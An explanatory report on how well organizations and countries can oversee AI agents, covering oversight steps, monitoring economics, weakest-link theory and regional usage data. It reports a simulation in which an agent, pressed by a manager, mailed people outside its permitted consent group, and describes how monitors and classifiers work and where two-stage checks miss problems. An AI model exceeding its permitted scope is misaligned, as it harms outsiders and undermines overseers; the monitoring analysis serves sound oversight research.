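# Uneven capacity to oversee AI agents across regions and smaller organizations

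## What it takes to oversee an AI agent, and who has to do it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, for example to send email, run code, look things up or change records. There is no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent products, counted a system as an agent only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and could change something outside the conversation. Oversight is everything that lets people know what an agent does, limit it, stop it and put right what it did. Oversight capacity is the staff, tools, knowledge and authority that an organization or a country has for this work. Almost anyone can buy an agent, but oversight capacity is harder to get, and large firms and rich countries start with more of it.

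*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulates a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, outsourced IT, no security function and a compliance consultant who works two days a month. The firm wants an agent to send clients their quarterly performance updates. Marketing to people without their consent is a crime in Hong Kong, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. A global bank giving the same agent this task in the same city would have the same statutory duties, but it would probably also have a committee that reviews such systems, staff who watch them while they run, and a written rule on who may receive what. At the small firm, the rule about consent may be unwritten and known only to the consultant, who may not be working on the day the mailing goes out.

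### The companies behind an agent

Several companies stand between the model and the mailing. The developer trains the model, the platform supplier sells or hosts the software through which the agent runs, and the deployer, here the asset manager or the bank, puts the agent to work on its own tasks. Sometimes one company fills two of these roles, as OpenAI does by training the model behind ChatGPT Agent and running the product. HubSpot, which sells business software, has its customers build agents on OpenAI's models by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product in which neither the platform nor the customer can fully see or control what the other contributed.

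Regulators and lawyers have been trying to divide the responsibility. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), no single entity controls the whole chain, so a law that puts the entire burden on one party makes it liable for matters it neither knows about nor controls. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes giving responsibility to whoever can best prevent, monitor or control the risk in question. Singapore has set out the chain in the most detail. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), holds deployers accountable for what their agents do and advises them to settle each supplier's obligations by contract. A later update separates the duties of platform providers from those of companies that build applications on the platforms, according to Baker McKenzie's summary, *Singapore IMDA updates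 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

### The work, step by step

Overseeing the mailing takes seven steps. Most have a part that is the same for every customer, which a supplier can build once, and a part that depends on each organization's rules and records.

| Step | Same for every customer | Depends on one organization |
|---|---|---|
| Know which agents are running | Platform supplier lists the agents on its platform; hired service searches accounts and devices | Deployer tracks down the rest and decides which may stay |
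| State each agent's purpose | Platform supplier provides a form or template | Deployer fills it in, perhaps with a consultant's help |
| Limit access | Developer and platform supplier build permission settings and safe defaults | Deployer decides which records and tools the task needs |
| Log actions | Developer and platform supplier record model calls and tool calls | Deployer keeps the logs of its own systems and joins them to the rest |
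| Check the logs by software | Developer, platform supplier or hired service runs general alarms | Deployer supplies the rules that define a breach |
| Judge what the software flags | Hired service weeds out false alarms and recognizes known attacks | Deployer's staff, or someone who knows the organization as well, decide the rest |
| Stop the agent and undo the damage | Platform supplier builds the stop control and the means to restore files; hired service can use them if it has the authority | Deployer corrects its records and deals with the people harmed |

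The inventory comes first because every later step depends on it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a registry that ties each agent to an authorized role. Staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are live, and the system should refuse access to any unregistered agent. A platform supplier can automate this for its own platform, but it cannot see an agent that an employee signed up for elsewhere on a private account.

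The written purpose states the agent's task and limits in its configuration. For the mailing, it was one sentence telling the agent to send quarterly updates to existing clients who count as professional investors and have consented to marketing, using only approved reporting fields. Under pressure from a simulated manager, the agent contacted people outside the permitted group in 4 of 15 runs with that sentence and in 13 of 15 without it. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a conceptual paper on small and medium-sized companies, calls for a full page that also names the forbidden actions, the person responsible and the shutdown procedure. A supplier can provide a template for that page but cannot know which clients the firm may write to.

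Limits on access enforce part of an agent's purpose in a way it cannot override. The usual rule, least privilege, gives the agent only the data and tools its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's example of too much access is a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings. IMDA adds that no user should be able to give an agent more access than that user has. This second rule may restrict very little in a 38-person firm where a partner can open every file. Built-in restrictions also vary by product. Agents for consumers tend to come with them, whereas Staufer and colleagues found that platforms on which businesses build their own agents, including Zapier and Salesforce, generally offer guardrails as optional modules and document little built-in protection.

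Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that confining agents cannot replace monitoring them, because confinement works only against failures somebody predicted. Monitoring means recording and checking an agent's actions while it works or soon after, and it requires more than copies of the agent's output. In the Hong Kong simulation, every email was correct and well written, but the list of recipients was wrong, and only the agent's database searches showed how the list had grown. At a real bank, Srikumar and Nguyen note, such records are scattered among companies that do not share them. One legal proposal, *Acting with AI* (2026), would require whichever of the developer and the deployer controls the recording to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Of the 30 products in the index, 12 offer either no usage monitoring or only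 a notice when the customer hits a usage limit.

People cannot read all of this, so software has to do the first pass, which is a heavier burden for some organizations than for others. IMDA suggests alarms for attempts at unauthorized access and for too many repeated tool calls in a short time, statistical searches for unusual behavior, and agents that monitor other agents. A supplier can run such alarms for thousands of customers at once. The mailing agent might well have set off none of them, because it had permission to search the contacts and send email. To catch it, the firm would need an alarm that compares each recipient with the firm's own consent records. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a similar check, which compares the agent's active objectives with an approved baseline, but a firm that never wrote down the agent's purpose has no baseline.

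A person then has to decide whether to approve what the agent proposes. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, and asks for human approval at chosen points, especially before actions that are hard to reverse. It counts sending communications among these, so under its advice the bank and the small firm would each need a person to approve the mailing. The approver would see entries marked "verbal - to confirm" in the consent column and would have to know how the law treats them. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, the reviewer must tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one, which also requires knowledge of the field. European law leaves a gap here. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design for human oversight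 and tell deployers how to carry it out, and requires deployers to use competent people for it, but does not require deployers to put the supplier's measures into practice.

Of the 30 products in the index, 20 document a way to pause or stop the agent, and four document none even though their agents run on their own. Some business platforms let the customer stop only all agents at once, so the customer might have to halt the invoices to stop the mailing. Software can restore a deleted file or an earlier version of a database, but it cannot unsend 200 emails. Whatever it has bought, the deployer must still make the apologies and corrections, and perhaps report to the regulator.

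A government carries out these steps itself only for its own agents. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* covers kill switches, rollback and a return to the last known safe state for systems in federal agencies. Its companion, *Agentic AI addendum statements whole AI lifecycle*, extends monitoring to agents and tools that run in outside systems. For agents run by others, governments can publish guidance, require logs and competent reviewers, inspect, and punish, but they also need staff who understand agents to use those powers.

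### What a small organization can and cannot buy

The shared parts are mostly engineering, which spreads easily because once a platform has a good stop control, its smallest customer has it too. The local parts do not spread this way. Koch and Wellbrock argue that models and platforms are for sale, but that no supplier can provide a firm's unwritten knowledge of how it handles its own invoices and customer exceptions. A developer's safety test is not enough either, because in the Hong Kong simulation the firm's own records determined which rule the agent broke.

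Small organizations are not necessarily worse off on every part of oversight that has to be done locally. Someone at a 38-person firm may know most of the clients by name, which nobody at a global bank does. But the firm has too few working hours, too few people with the authority to refuse a partner's request, and nobody whose job is to turn what the staff know into a configuration. Voroshilov thinks this is easily fixed by writing a paragraph, and calls it a problem of specification rather than resources. That may be too optimistic, because whoever writes the paragraph has to know the law and realize the paragraph is needed. Voroshilov also designed the remedy and has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI.

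The division shifts when the agent runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on machines the developer does not control. The developer can then no longer detect misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw a faulty version. If a cloud company hosts the model, that company can take over much of this work. If the deployer runs the model on its own computers, it must do the shared parts itself, although it gains complete logs and keeps its data in-house. In both cases the deployer remains responsible for the local parts. Nearly all the products in the index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so most have a developer that is able to monitor their use. But the index included only products with a large public following or a large or prominent company behind them, so it provides little evidence about the agents organizations assemble for themselves.

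### Three claims and four forecasts

The worry about uneven oversight combines three claims, and each can be true or false without the others:

1. Agents are spreading to organizations and countries with little oversight capacity.
2. Oversight capacity is not following them there.
3. The resulting gap harms other people as well as the deployer.

Records of who uses agents, and for what, help show how far agents have spread. If organizations with few staff mostly use chatbots that only answer questions, there is less to worry about than adoption figures suggest. Testing whether the capacity to oversee agents keeps up requires counting specialists, audits and purchased services, and finding out whether built-in safeguards work for customers who never touch the settings. How far the gap is a public problem depends on whether it harms others. An agent that muddles a firm's own meeting calendar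 hurts the firm, which can weigh that risk against the savings. The mailing agent's unlawful messages went to outsiders who had no say in how the firm ran it. People in that position may not know that an agent is involved. For 21 of the 30 products in the index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the system is an AI.

Forecasts differ mainly over the second and third claims. Pessimists expect the gap to widen because it is easier to copy agents than to train people to supervise them. Others expect suppliers to build oversight into their products, since a few companies already supply most agents and can protect all their customers at once. Others expect organizations without a monitoring team to pay an outside one. Some consider the whole question secondary because they think the most serious dangers come from the most capable models, which developers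 hold and use before anyone else.

### Why cybersecurity is the usual comparison

There is little direct evidence on any of this, partly because agents are new. Of the 30 products in the index, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Companies also publish little. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, and when they asked the companies for corrections, only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Any logs that firms keep of their agents' actions stay inside the firm. Simulations can fill some of the gap, but the Hong Kong simulation covers only one invented company and one task.

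Cybersecurity work looks similar and has a much longer record, with decades of figures on staffing, spending and breaches. Teams collect logs, software raises alarms, people sort the real alarms from the false ones, and companies too small to have a team can hire one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to handle agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, reasoning that AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. The comparison fits best when an attacker hijacks an agent, and less well in a case like the mailing, where there was no intruder and the agent used access its owner had given it to write to people it should not have contacted.

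## Economic theory: why oversight costs small organizations more

Some oversight costs are the same however many agents an organization runs. Someone has to choose and connect the monitoring software, write the rules and be on duty to respond to alarms. Other costs, such as storing logs and running automated checks on them, grow with every agent. If F is the annual fixed cost, m the annual cost of each additional agent and n the number of agents, the organization pays F + mn a year, or F/n + m per agent.

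### One seat, ten agents or ten thousand

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or almost five people working about 36 hours each. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five costs $100,000 a year, so that F is $500,000, and that logs and automated checks cost $200 per agent. A firm with 10 agents then pays $50,200 per agent, and a firm with 10,000 pays $250. Most of the difference is pay for idle time. If each agent raises one alarm a week and a person needs a minute to judge it, 10,000 agents create about 167 hours of work a week, while 10 agents create ten minutes.

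No firm would hire five people to watch 10 agents. Suppose monitoring costs $500,000 a year plus $200 per agent, and prevents $1,200 of harm per agent each year. It then pays for itself only if the firm has more than 500 agents. A smaller firm saves money by not monitoring, although each of its agents is as risky as any at the large firm. If half the harm falls on outsiders and the firm ignores that half, the threshold rises to 1,250 agents. Fixed costs may therefore not show up as high spending by small firms, because many of them will not monitor at all.

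The example exaggerates the gap in two ways. A bank with 10,000 agents has many departments with their own rules, so its fixed costs are higher than a small firm's. A small firm can also do without round-the-clock monitoring, for instance by having a manager read the log each weekday morning. It would then react more slowly, since an agent that goes wrong at 6 p.m. on Friday has 63 hours before anyone looks at 9 a.m. on Monday. Oversight during office hours would have been enough for the Hong Kong mailing, because a person could have checked the recipient list before anything went out, but an agent that answers customers at night is harder to cover.

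Oversight also costs governments more per resident in small countries. A team able to inspect agents might cost $5 million a year, which is $5 per resident in a country of one million people and 10 cents in a country of 50 million. Lower salaries reduce the cost in poorer countries, but less for specialists who could work abroad.

### Sharing the seat

A provider that oversees agents for N customers can divide the fixed cost among them. Each customer pays F/N + c + mn, where c is the cost of learning that customer's rules. With 100 customers and c at $20,000, again an invented figure, the firm with 10 agents pays $5,000 + $20,000 + $2,000, or $27,000, about a twentieth of what it would pay alone. If the provider grows to 1,000 customers, the bill falls only to $22,500, because c now makes up most of it.

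For the Hong Kong asset manager, c would include understanding the consent records and keeping that knowledge up to date. A provider that serves only Hong Kong asset managers could learn the marketing law once for all of them, but it would have fewer customers to share its fixed costs.

In *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line*, Joe Levy argues that a shared defense improves with every customer, because handling each threat strengthens it against the next. Levy's company, Sophos, sells such a service. His argument is sound for attacks, which criminals repeat from one victim to the next. It is weaker for mistakes like the mailing, because one firm's faulty recipient list reveals little about another's.

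### What automated monitoring costs

Logging alone can be expensive. In Srikumar and Nguyen's bank example, recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call would produce more data than the bank could practically store and process. They suggest two methods from network security: recording only a sample of the traffic, sometimes one packet in 1,000, and monitoring high-stakes systems more closely than the rest. Sampling can reveal trends but is likely to miss a single mistake. If a firm recorded one action in 1,000, a mailing of 200 emails would have about an 18% chance of appearing in the log at all. The firm therefore has to decide beforehand which agents are high-stakes, which again requires local knowledge.

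Automated checks have become much cheaper in at least one case. Anthropic uses classifiers to screen conversations with its Claude models for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version added 23.7% to computing costs. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new version adds about 1%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how they cut costs by checking all traffic lightly and examining only a small part of it closely. They began with a classifier that reads question and answer together, which was harder to fool than the old system but cost about 50% more. They then put a lighter classifier in front of it, which read all the traffic and passed on about 10%. The lighter classifier accounted for about 77% of the total cost, so they replaced it with a probe, a small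 calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer. The final system cost less than a fortieth as much as the original classifier and refused only 0.05% of harmless requests.

A small deployer cannot assume that its own checks will cost 1%. The probe needs access to the model's internals, which the developer has but a customer renting the model does not. The customer would have to run a second model as a filter, which added about 25% when Anthropic tried it with two of its older models. The two-stage design can also miss problems because, as *Exstill* (2026) points out, the stronger check sees only what the first one flags. Unlike a check on marketing consent, one weapons classifier can serve every customer. Even for developers, monitoring agents can cost more than screening for weapons. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI uses significant computing power to check all tool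 use by its Astra model for misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what its developers intended.

### Will cheaper models close the gap?

The best argument that automated monitoring will become affordable comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later, but even the slower rate would soon make a fixed set of checks very cheap.

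*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much smaller fall. It finds that list prices per token, adjusted for quality, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas Roodman and Bye track the lowest price of reaching a given score. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but the data include only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's estimate, so they cannot test that estimate. Epoch's figure is the better guide for a fixed job, such as checking recipients against a consent list. A firm that needs its monitor to keep up with the newest agents will save less, because new models tend to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass.

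Firms will also have more agent work to check. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in computing capacity for agents at 4.6-fold in a year. If a firm's use of agents grew that fast, its bill for automated checks would fall by about two-thirds at Epoch's rate of price decline but almost triple at Zhu's.

Even a 13-fold fall in the cost of automated checks helps large deployers more. In the example above, it cuts the yearly cost from $200 to about $15 per agent. The firm with 10,000 agents saves 74%, as its total bill drops from $2.5 million to about $654,000. The firm with 10 agents, buying from the shared provider, saves 7%, because nearly all of its bill is for learning its rules and for its share of the staffed seat.

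But if AI can also do the work of the person in the seat, a firm with 10 agents could pay for ten minutes of judgment a week instead of a share in five salaries, and most of the fixed cost would disappear. A model could also reduce c by reading the firm's records and questioning its staff. People at the firm would still have to decide how much risk to accept and enforce that decision, and cheaper models would not make their time cheaper. Whether models close the gap therefore depends more on how much of this judgment they can take over than on their price.

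### When one organization's low effort hurts others

In many systems, one party's safety depends on what others do. The discussion so far has left this out by assuming that each deployer pays for its own oversight and is the only one to benefit from it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and Hal Varian applied them to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Reliability may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts (total effort), the lowest effort (weakest link) or the highest (best shot).

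Suppose a bank and a small firm depend on the same system, and an hour of checking it costs either of them $100. The first hour is worth $4,000 to the bank, the second $2,000, and the nth $4,000/n. The small firm has less at stake, so the nth hour is worth only $500/n to it. If each decides alone, the bank would stop at 40 hours and the small firm at 5, because any further hour would be worth less to them than the $100 it costs.

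| Case | Example with AI agents | What each chooses | Protection | Best for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Both report faults in a shared agent platform, and each report helps the supplier fix it | Bank 40, small firm 0 | 40 | 45 in total |
| Weakest link | Their agents exchange a client's file, and a thief can trick whichever agent has the poorer watch | Bank 5, small firm 5 | 5 | 22.5 each |
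| Best shot | Whoever searches a model most deeply finds its worst flaw, and the developer repairs it for everyone | Bank 40, small firm 0 | 40 | 45 by one of them |

Under total effort and best shot, the small firm does nothing and still gets nearly all the protection it could want. Uneven capacity does little harm in these two cases, provided a large organization cares enough to do the work. Under weakest link, the small firm's limit also limits the bank. A sixth hour of checking would give the bank no more protection, so it stops at 5.

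The bank then has a good reason to help, because raising both firms to 22.5 hours would be worth about $6,000 to it, and the extra hours would cost only $3,500 even if it paid for both. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, reach a similar conclusion for parties who do not know each other's costs. They find that lowering the cost of effort for just one party benefits all of them. Herr, Morgus and colleagues (2022), in *Buying down risk*, describe a well-known cybersecurity example of the danger of a weak link, in which attackers broke into a small heating and air-conditioning contractor and from there reached the cash registers of the retailer Target, bypassing the retailer's own security.

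The weakest-link problem arises from differences between the parties. Varian shows that when all parties have the same costs and benefits, they choose the effort that is best for the group, however many of them there are. When costs differ, each new party may be the one least able to keep up, so reliability falls as the system grows. For example, if every deployer has a 1% chance of being careless, a chain of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one careless deployer. When reliability depends on total effort, growth helps, because it raises the chance that someone can do the work at low cost.

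People in experiments behave roughly as the theory implies. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer strongly confirmed their prediction that free riding would be lowest in weakest-link games and highest in best-shot games. This is encouraging for partners who can see each other's effort, but firms whose agents exchange files usually cannot see how closely the other firm monitors its agents.

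Several layers of oversight can also weaken each other. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that a system with more backup can be less reliable because each person leaves the work to the others. If a developer and a deployer each catch 90% of errors independently, together they miss 1%. If each relaxes and catches only 60%, they miss 16%, more than the 10% that one careful checker would miss alone.

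The right legal rule also depends on the case. Varian finds that under total effort, the law should put the cost of failure on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. *Delegation Rights* proposes a similar rule for agents. This does not work in general for a weakest link, because everyone has to make an effort. Courts would instead need to set a standard of care and hold liable anyone who falls short of it. A 38-person firm could be unable to meet a standard based on a bank's means, but lowering the standard to what the firm can manage could leave the bank exposed.

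The Hong Kong mailing fits none of the three cases. The asset manager's mistake harmed outsiders but not the bank, and the bank's oversight did not protect the asset manager's clients. More effort elsewhere would have protected those outsiders only if it had gone into a safeguard that the asset manager itself used.

### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Even an organization with money to spend may not know what to buy. George Akerlof, in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller can tell them apart. A paper by Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, quoted in *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), illustrates this with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but no owner of a good car would accept it, so the price falls toward $1,000. Likewise, people who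 cannot tell a good antivirus product from a bad one may as well pay $10 as $20. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson blames insecurity on bad incentives of this kind at least as much as on technical shortcomings.

Organizations that deploy more agents should find it easier to judge how well a monitoring service works. Suppose 10 agents cause one serious breach every five years. At the same rate, 10,000 agents cause 200 a year. The larger deployer could then find out within months whether a service catches 90% of breaches or 50%, provided that the missed ones come to light, while the smaller one might wait decades. A small firm has less of a problem when it uses the same built-in safeguard as everyone else, because it can rely on other people's tests. But nobody else will test how well a service enforces the firm's own rules.

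*The Market for Silver Bullets* disputes the lemons model's assumption that sellers of security know more than buyers. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) makes the same argument and cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its own controls as equally effective, regardless of its spending or number of incidents. That counts against the idea that large buyers learn from experience, or at least suggests that they do not use what they could learn. The remedy also depends on what sellers know. Sellers who know their product is good can prove it with a warranty or a certificate, but if nobody knows, someone first has to develop a test.

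### The security poverty line

Wendy Nather, then an analyst at 451 Research, coined the term "security poverty line" for the level below which an organization cannot afford effective security. In *security poverty line and junk food* (2011), Nather estimated that $2,000 would buy mostly firewalls, antivirus software and a scanner that lists problems the owner cannot afford to fix, but would not cover monitoring. Free software did not help much, because a dentist's office has nobody to install and maintain it. Such organizations depend heavily on outside companies, and end up letting those companies make decisions about risk that the organizations should make themselves. Nather also doubted that anyone could say what security a 50-person company needs, even if it had unlimited money.

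Cisco's *Breaking the cycle of security poverty* gives Nather's later list of what these organizations lack: money, expertise, capability and influence. The cost model covers money and much of expertise but leaves out the other two. An organization lacks capability when it has a safeguard but cannot put it in place, for example because its platform cannot stop one agent without stopping them all. It lacks influence when its supplier has no reason to change the platform for a customer with 10 agents, though the supplier might do so if a bank with 10,000 agents asked.

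Some large organizations fall below the line, and some small ones are above it. Herr and colleagues cite a Senate report that found eight US federal agencies seriously underinvesting in cybersecurity. They also cite a 2019 British survey in which only 36% of small and medium-sized firms placed themselves below the line, although firms without expertise may not be good judges. Levy describes 200-person manufacturers that protect themselves well and global companies that do not. If the four shortages reinforce each other, removing only one may achieve little.

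### Predictions that evidence can test

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Small deployers go without monitoring, and many catch up once they can share a provider | Small and large deployers monitor similar agents about equally often |
| Local knowledge | Bought or built-in protection stops common attacks but misses breaches of a customer's own rules | Outside services catch mistakes like the mailing as well as the customer's staff do |
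| Falling model prices | Small deployers monitor more each year without outside help | Prices keep falling but the gap stays the same or grows |
| Weakest link | Failures at small organizations reach well-guarded partners, some of which pay for their suppliers' oversight | Nearly all the harm stays with the deployer and its own customers |
| Best shot | A developer's repair protects even customers who do nothing | Small customers keep suffering from flaws the developer has already repaired |
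| Hidden quality | Better services can charge little more until independent tests appear | Prices follow measured quality even without such tests |
| Poverty line | Organizations that lack staff leave free tools unused | Free tools alone are enough to raise their level of protection |

Giving small organizations free monitoring software would help distinguish these explanations. If price is the main obstacle, most will use the software and have fewer failures. If local knowledge is the obstacle, they will switch it on and stop common attacks, but mistakes like the mailing will continue. If they are below the poverty line, many will never install it, and safeguards that need no action from the customer should do much better than free tools that need setting up.

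## Usage records: where AI agents are spreading and how much users delegate

Technology companies record how people use their products, but nearly all the published figures count everyone who uses any kind of generative AI, from a student who wants a summary to a programmer running several agents at once. This makes it hard to check whether agents are spreading to places with little oversight capacity.

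### How Microsoft estimates AI use

Microsoft publishes the widest-ranging figures. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which covers 147 economies. Microsoft starts with telemetry, the anonymized usage records that devices send it. Because it receives records from only some of a country's devices, it then adjusts for how many people have computers, how many use phones and how many are online.

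As a simplified example, suppose that 30% of the people Microsoft can observe in a country used an AI tool, and that half the population is online. The estimate would be 15%, assuming that the other people online use AI at the same rate. That assumption matters most where few people own a computer and most go online by phone. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Microsoft's records alone may bias the results. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes the estimates, adds that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

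Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the series up to March 2026. The second-quarter figures come from Microsoft's September edition, as reported by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). In that report, the Global North means wealthy industrial countries, such as the United States, South Korea, Japan, Israel and New Zealand, and the Global South means developing countries, including most of Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia.

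| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

### A wider gap and a steady ratio

Microsoft describes these figures as a widening divide. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that use grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South in the second half of 2025, and the next edition reports that it grew more than twice as fast. Both comparisons are in percentage points. Relative to its starting level, use grew by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the whole series, so the ratio between them stayed near 1.8.

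The gap in points matters for judging who benefits from AI, but for oversight the more useful number is how much AI is used in countries where few people can oversee it. The share of people using AI in the South rose by about a quarter in little more than a year. Unless the number of people there who can oversee AI systems grew as fast, each of them now has more AI use to oversee.

Most AI users already live in the Global South, although people there are less likely to use AI than people in the North. RYT9 puts average use among the world's working-age people at 18.8% for the second quarter. Given rates of 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, that average implies that the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age people and the South has about 68% of all users.

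Much of the difference in AI use between North and South comes from access to the internet. By Microsoft's figures, about 90% of people in the North are online and 66% in the South. Among people who are online, about 31% in the North and 23% in the South used AI in the first quarter of 2026. Counting only these people lowers the North-to-South ratio of AI use from 1.8 to 1.3. This is partly a result of the method, since Microsoft uses internet access to scale its estimates. But Misra and colleagues found substantial latent demand among internet users in lower-income countries, so AI use will probably grow as more people get online.

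The averages also hide large differences between countries. In the first quarter of 2026, 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 63.4% in Singapore used AI, compared with 31.3% in the United States, which ranked 21st. In Thailand only 12.4% did, but that share had grown by 36% since the first half of 2025. Twelve of the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest were in Asia, including Laos and Cambodia. Microsoft credits much of the growth in Asia to models that work better in local languages.

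### Agents in the records

Microsoft counts somebody who asked one question all quarter the same as somebody who runs agents every day. Records from GitHub, a Microsoft site where programmers store and share code, come closer to measuring what agents do. Coding agents were involved in about 83,000 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold rise. Over roughly the same period, the share of the world's working-age people using AI rose by less than a fifth, from 15.1% to 17.8%.

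The number of AI users is therefore a poor guide to how fast agents are spreading. But the GitHub figure covers only programming and, as Microsoft notes, only a fraction of the coding done with AI. It is also a worldwide total, so it can't show whether agents are spreading through the Global South as fast as in the North or hardly at all.

Unlike most usage records, pull requests contain some evidence of oversight, because somebody usually has to accept a change before it becomes part of the shared code. However, the acceptance does not show whether that person read the change. In a project run by one programmer, the person who assigned the agent its task may be the only one available to approve its work.

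In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) examined conversations in the Claude chat app and traffic through Anthropic's API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. They classed 77% of business API use as automation, meaning that the user hands Claude a task to complete, compared with about half of the conversations in the app. Not all of that API use involves agents. For example, it includes programs that send Claude one document after another for translation. API use is still closer to agent use than chat is, but the report gives a geographic breakdown only for chat.

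### Anthropic's index and the pace of convergence

To compare countries, Appel and colleagues divide each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A value of 1 means a country uses Claude as much as its working-age population would predict. From a sample of one million conversations, they calculated 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. The index rises strongly with income, as Microsoft's estimates do.

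This index shows much larger differences than Microsoft's data. People in Singapore use Claude 23 times as much as people in Nigeria, whereas Microsoft found that use of any AI product is less than twice as common in the Global North as in the South. The gap is larger partly because single countries differ more than averages of large groups do. The index also covers only one company's product, and it counts conversations, so heavy users count for more than occasional ones. If agents spread the way heavy use does, they will be more concentrated in rich countries than Microsoft's figures suggest.

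Anthropic later used the index to ask whether places with little use are catching up. Its convergence model compares the logarithm of each place's index in one quarter with the logarithm in the next:

log(index next quarter) = β × log(index this quarter)

If β is below 1, every place moves toward an index of 1, faster when β is smaller. If β equals 1, the differences persist. The half-life, the time it takes to close half the distance to 1, is ln(0.5) / ln(β) quarters.

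With β at 0.77, the half-life is 2.7 quarters, or about eight months. With β at 0.99, it is 69 quarters, or about 17 years. Because the distance is logarithmic, one half-life would take India from 0.27 to 0.52, or about half the use its population would predict. India could reach that level either within a year or in the 2040s, depending on β, which is hard to measure.

Random error makes convergence look faster than it is. If a state or country has an unusually low figure in one quarter because of sampling chance, its figure will tend to be closer to normal in the next, even if nothing there has changed. If random error made up 22% of the variation between places in the first quarter, a true β of 0.99 would be estimated as 0.77. The risk is greatest for places with few conversations in the sample.

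In Anthropic's data for late 2025, AI use was converging across US states but not across countries. Noise may explain some of the convergence among states. The lack of convergence among countries fits Microsoft's figures, in which the ratio of AI use in the Global North to that in the Global South hardly changed.

Even with a steady ratio between North and South, the South would reach the North's present level of AI use in about three years at its recent rate of growth. Appel and colleagues point out that electricity took more than 30 years to get from cities to farms. Countries in the South may therefore have little time to train people for oversight before AI use there is as common as it is in rich countries today.

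### Who hands over whole tasks

How people use AI may matter more for oversight than how many people use it. Appel and colleagues sort conversations into automation and augmentation. Automation covers directive use, in which the user assigns a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, and feedback loops, in which the user reports back as needed, for instance with an error message. Augmentation covers asking for explanations, collaborating with Claude, and having Claude check the user's own work.

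After adjusting for differences in task mix, they found that people in low-use countries were more likely to delegate complete tasks. The adjustment matters because programmers often delegate, and coding made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. Later figures from Anthropic are consistent with this finding. On a five-point scale of how much autonomy users gave Claude, Indian users scored 3.60 against a benchmark of 3.38, a small difference equal to about 6% of the scale's range.

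Anthropic has also reported that, across countries, 1% more use per person goes with about 3% less automation, but only the direction of this effect is safe to use. The figure cannot be a proportional rule, because doubling a country's use would then cut automation by almost 90%. Singapore uses Claude 17 times as much per person as India, so its automation would be close to zero, which is implausible when automation makes up about half of all conversations.

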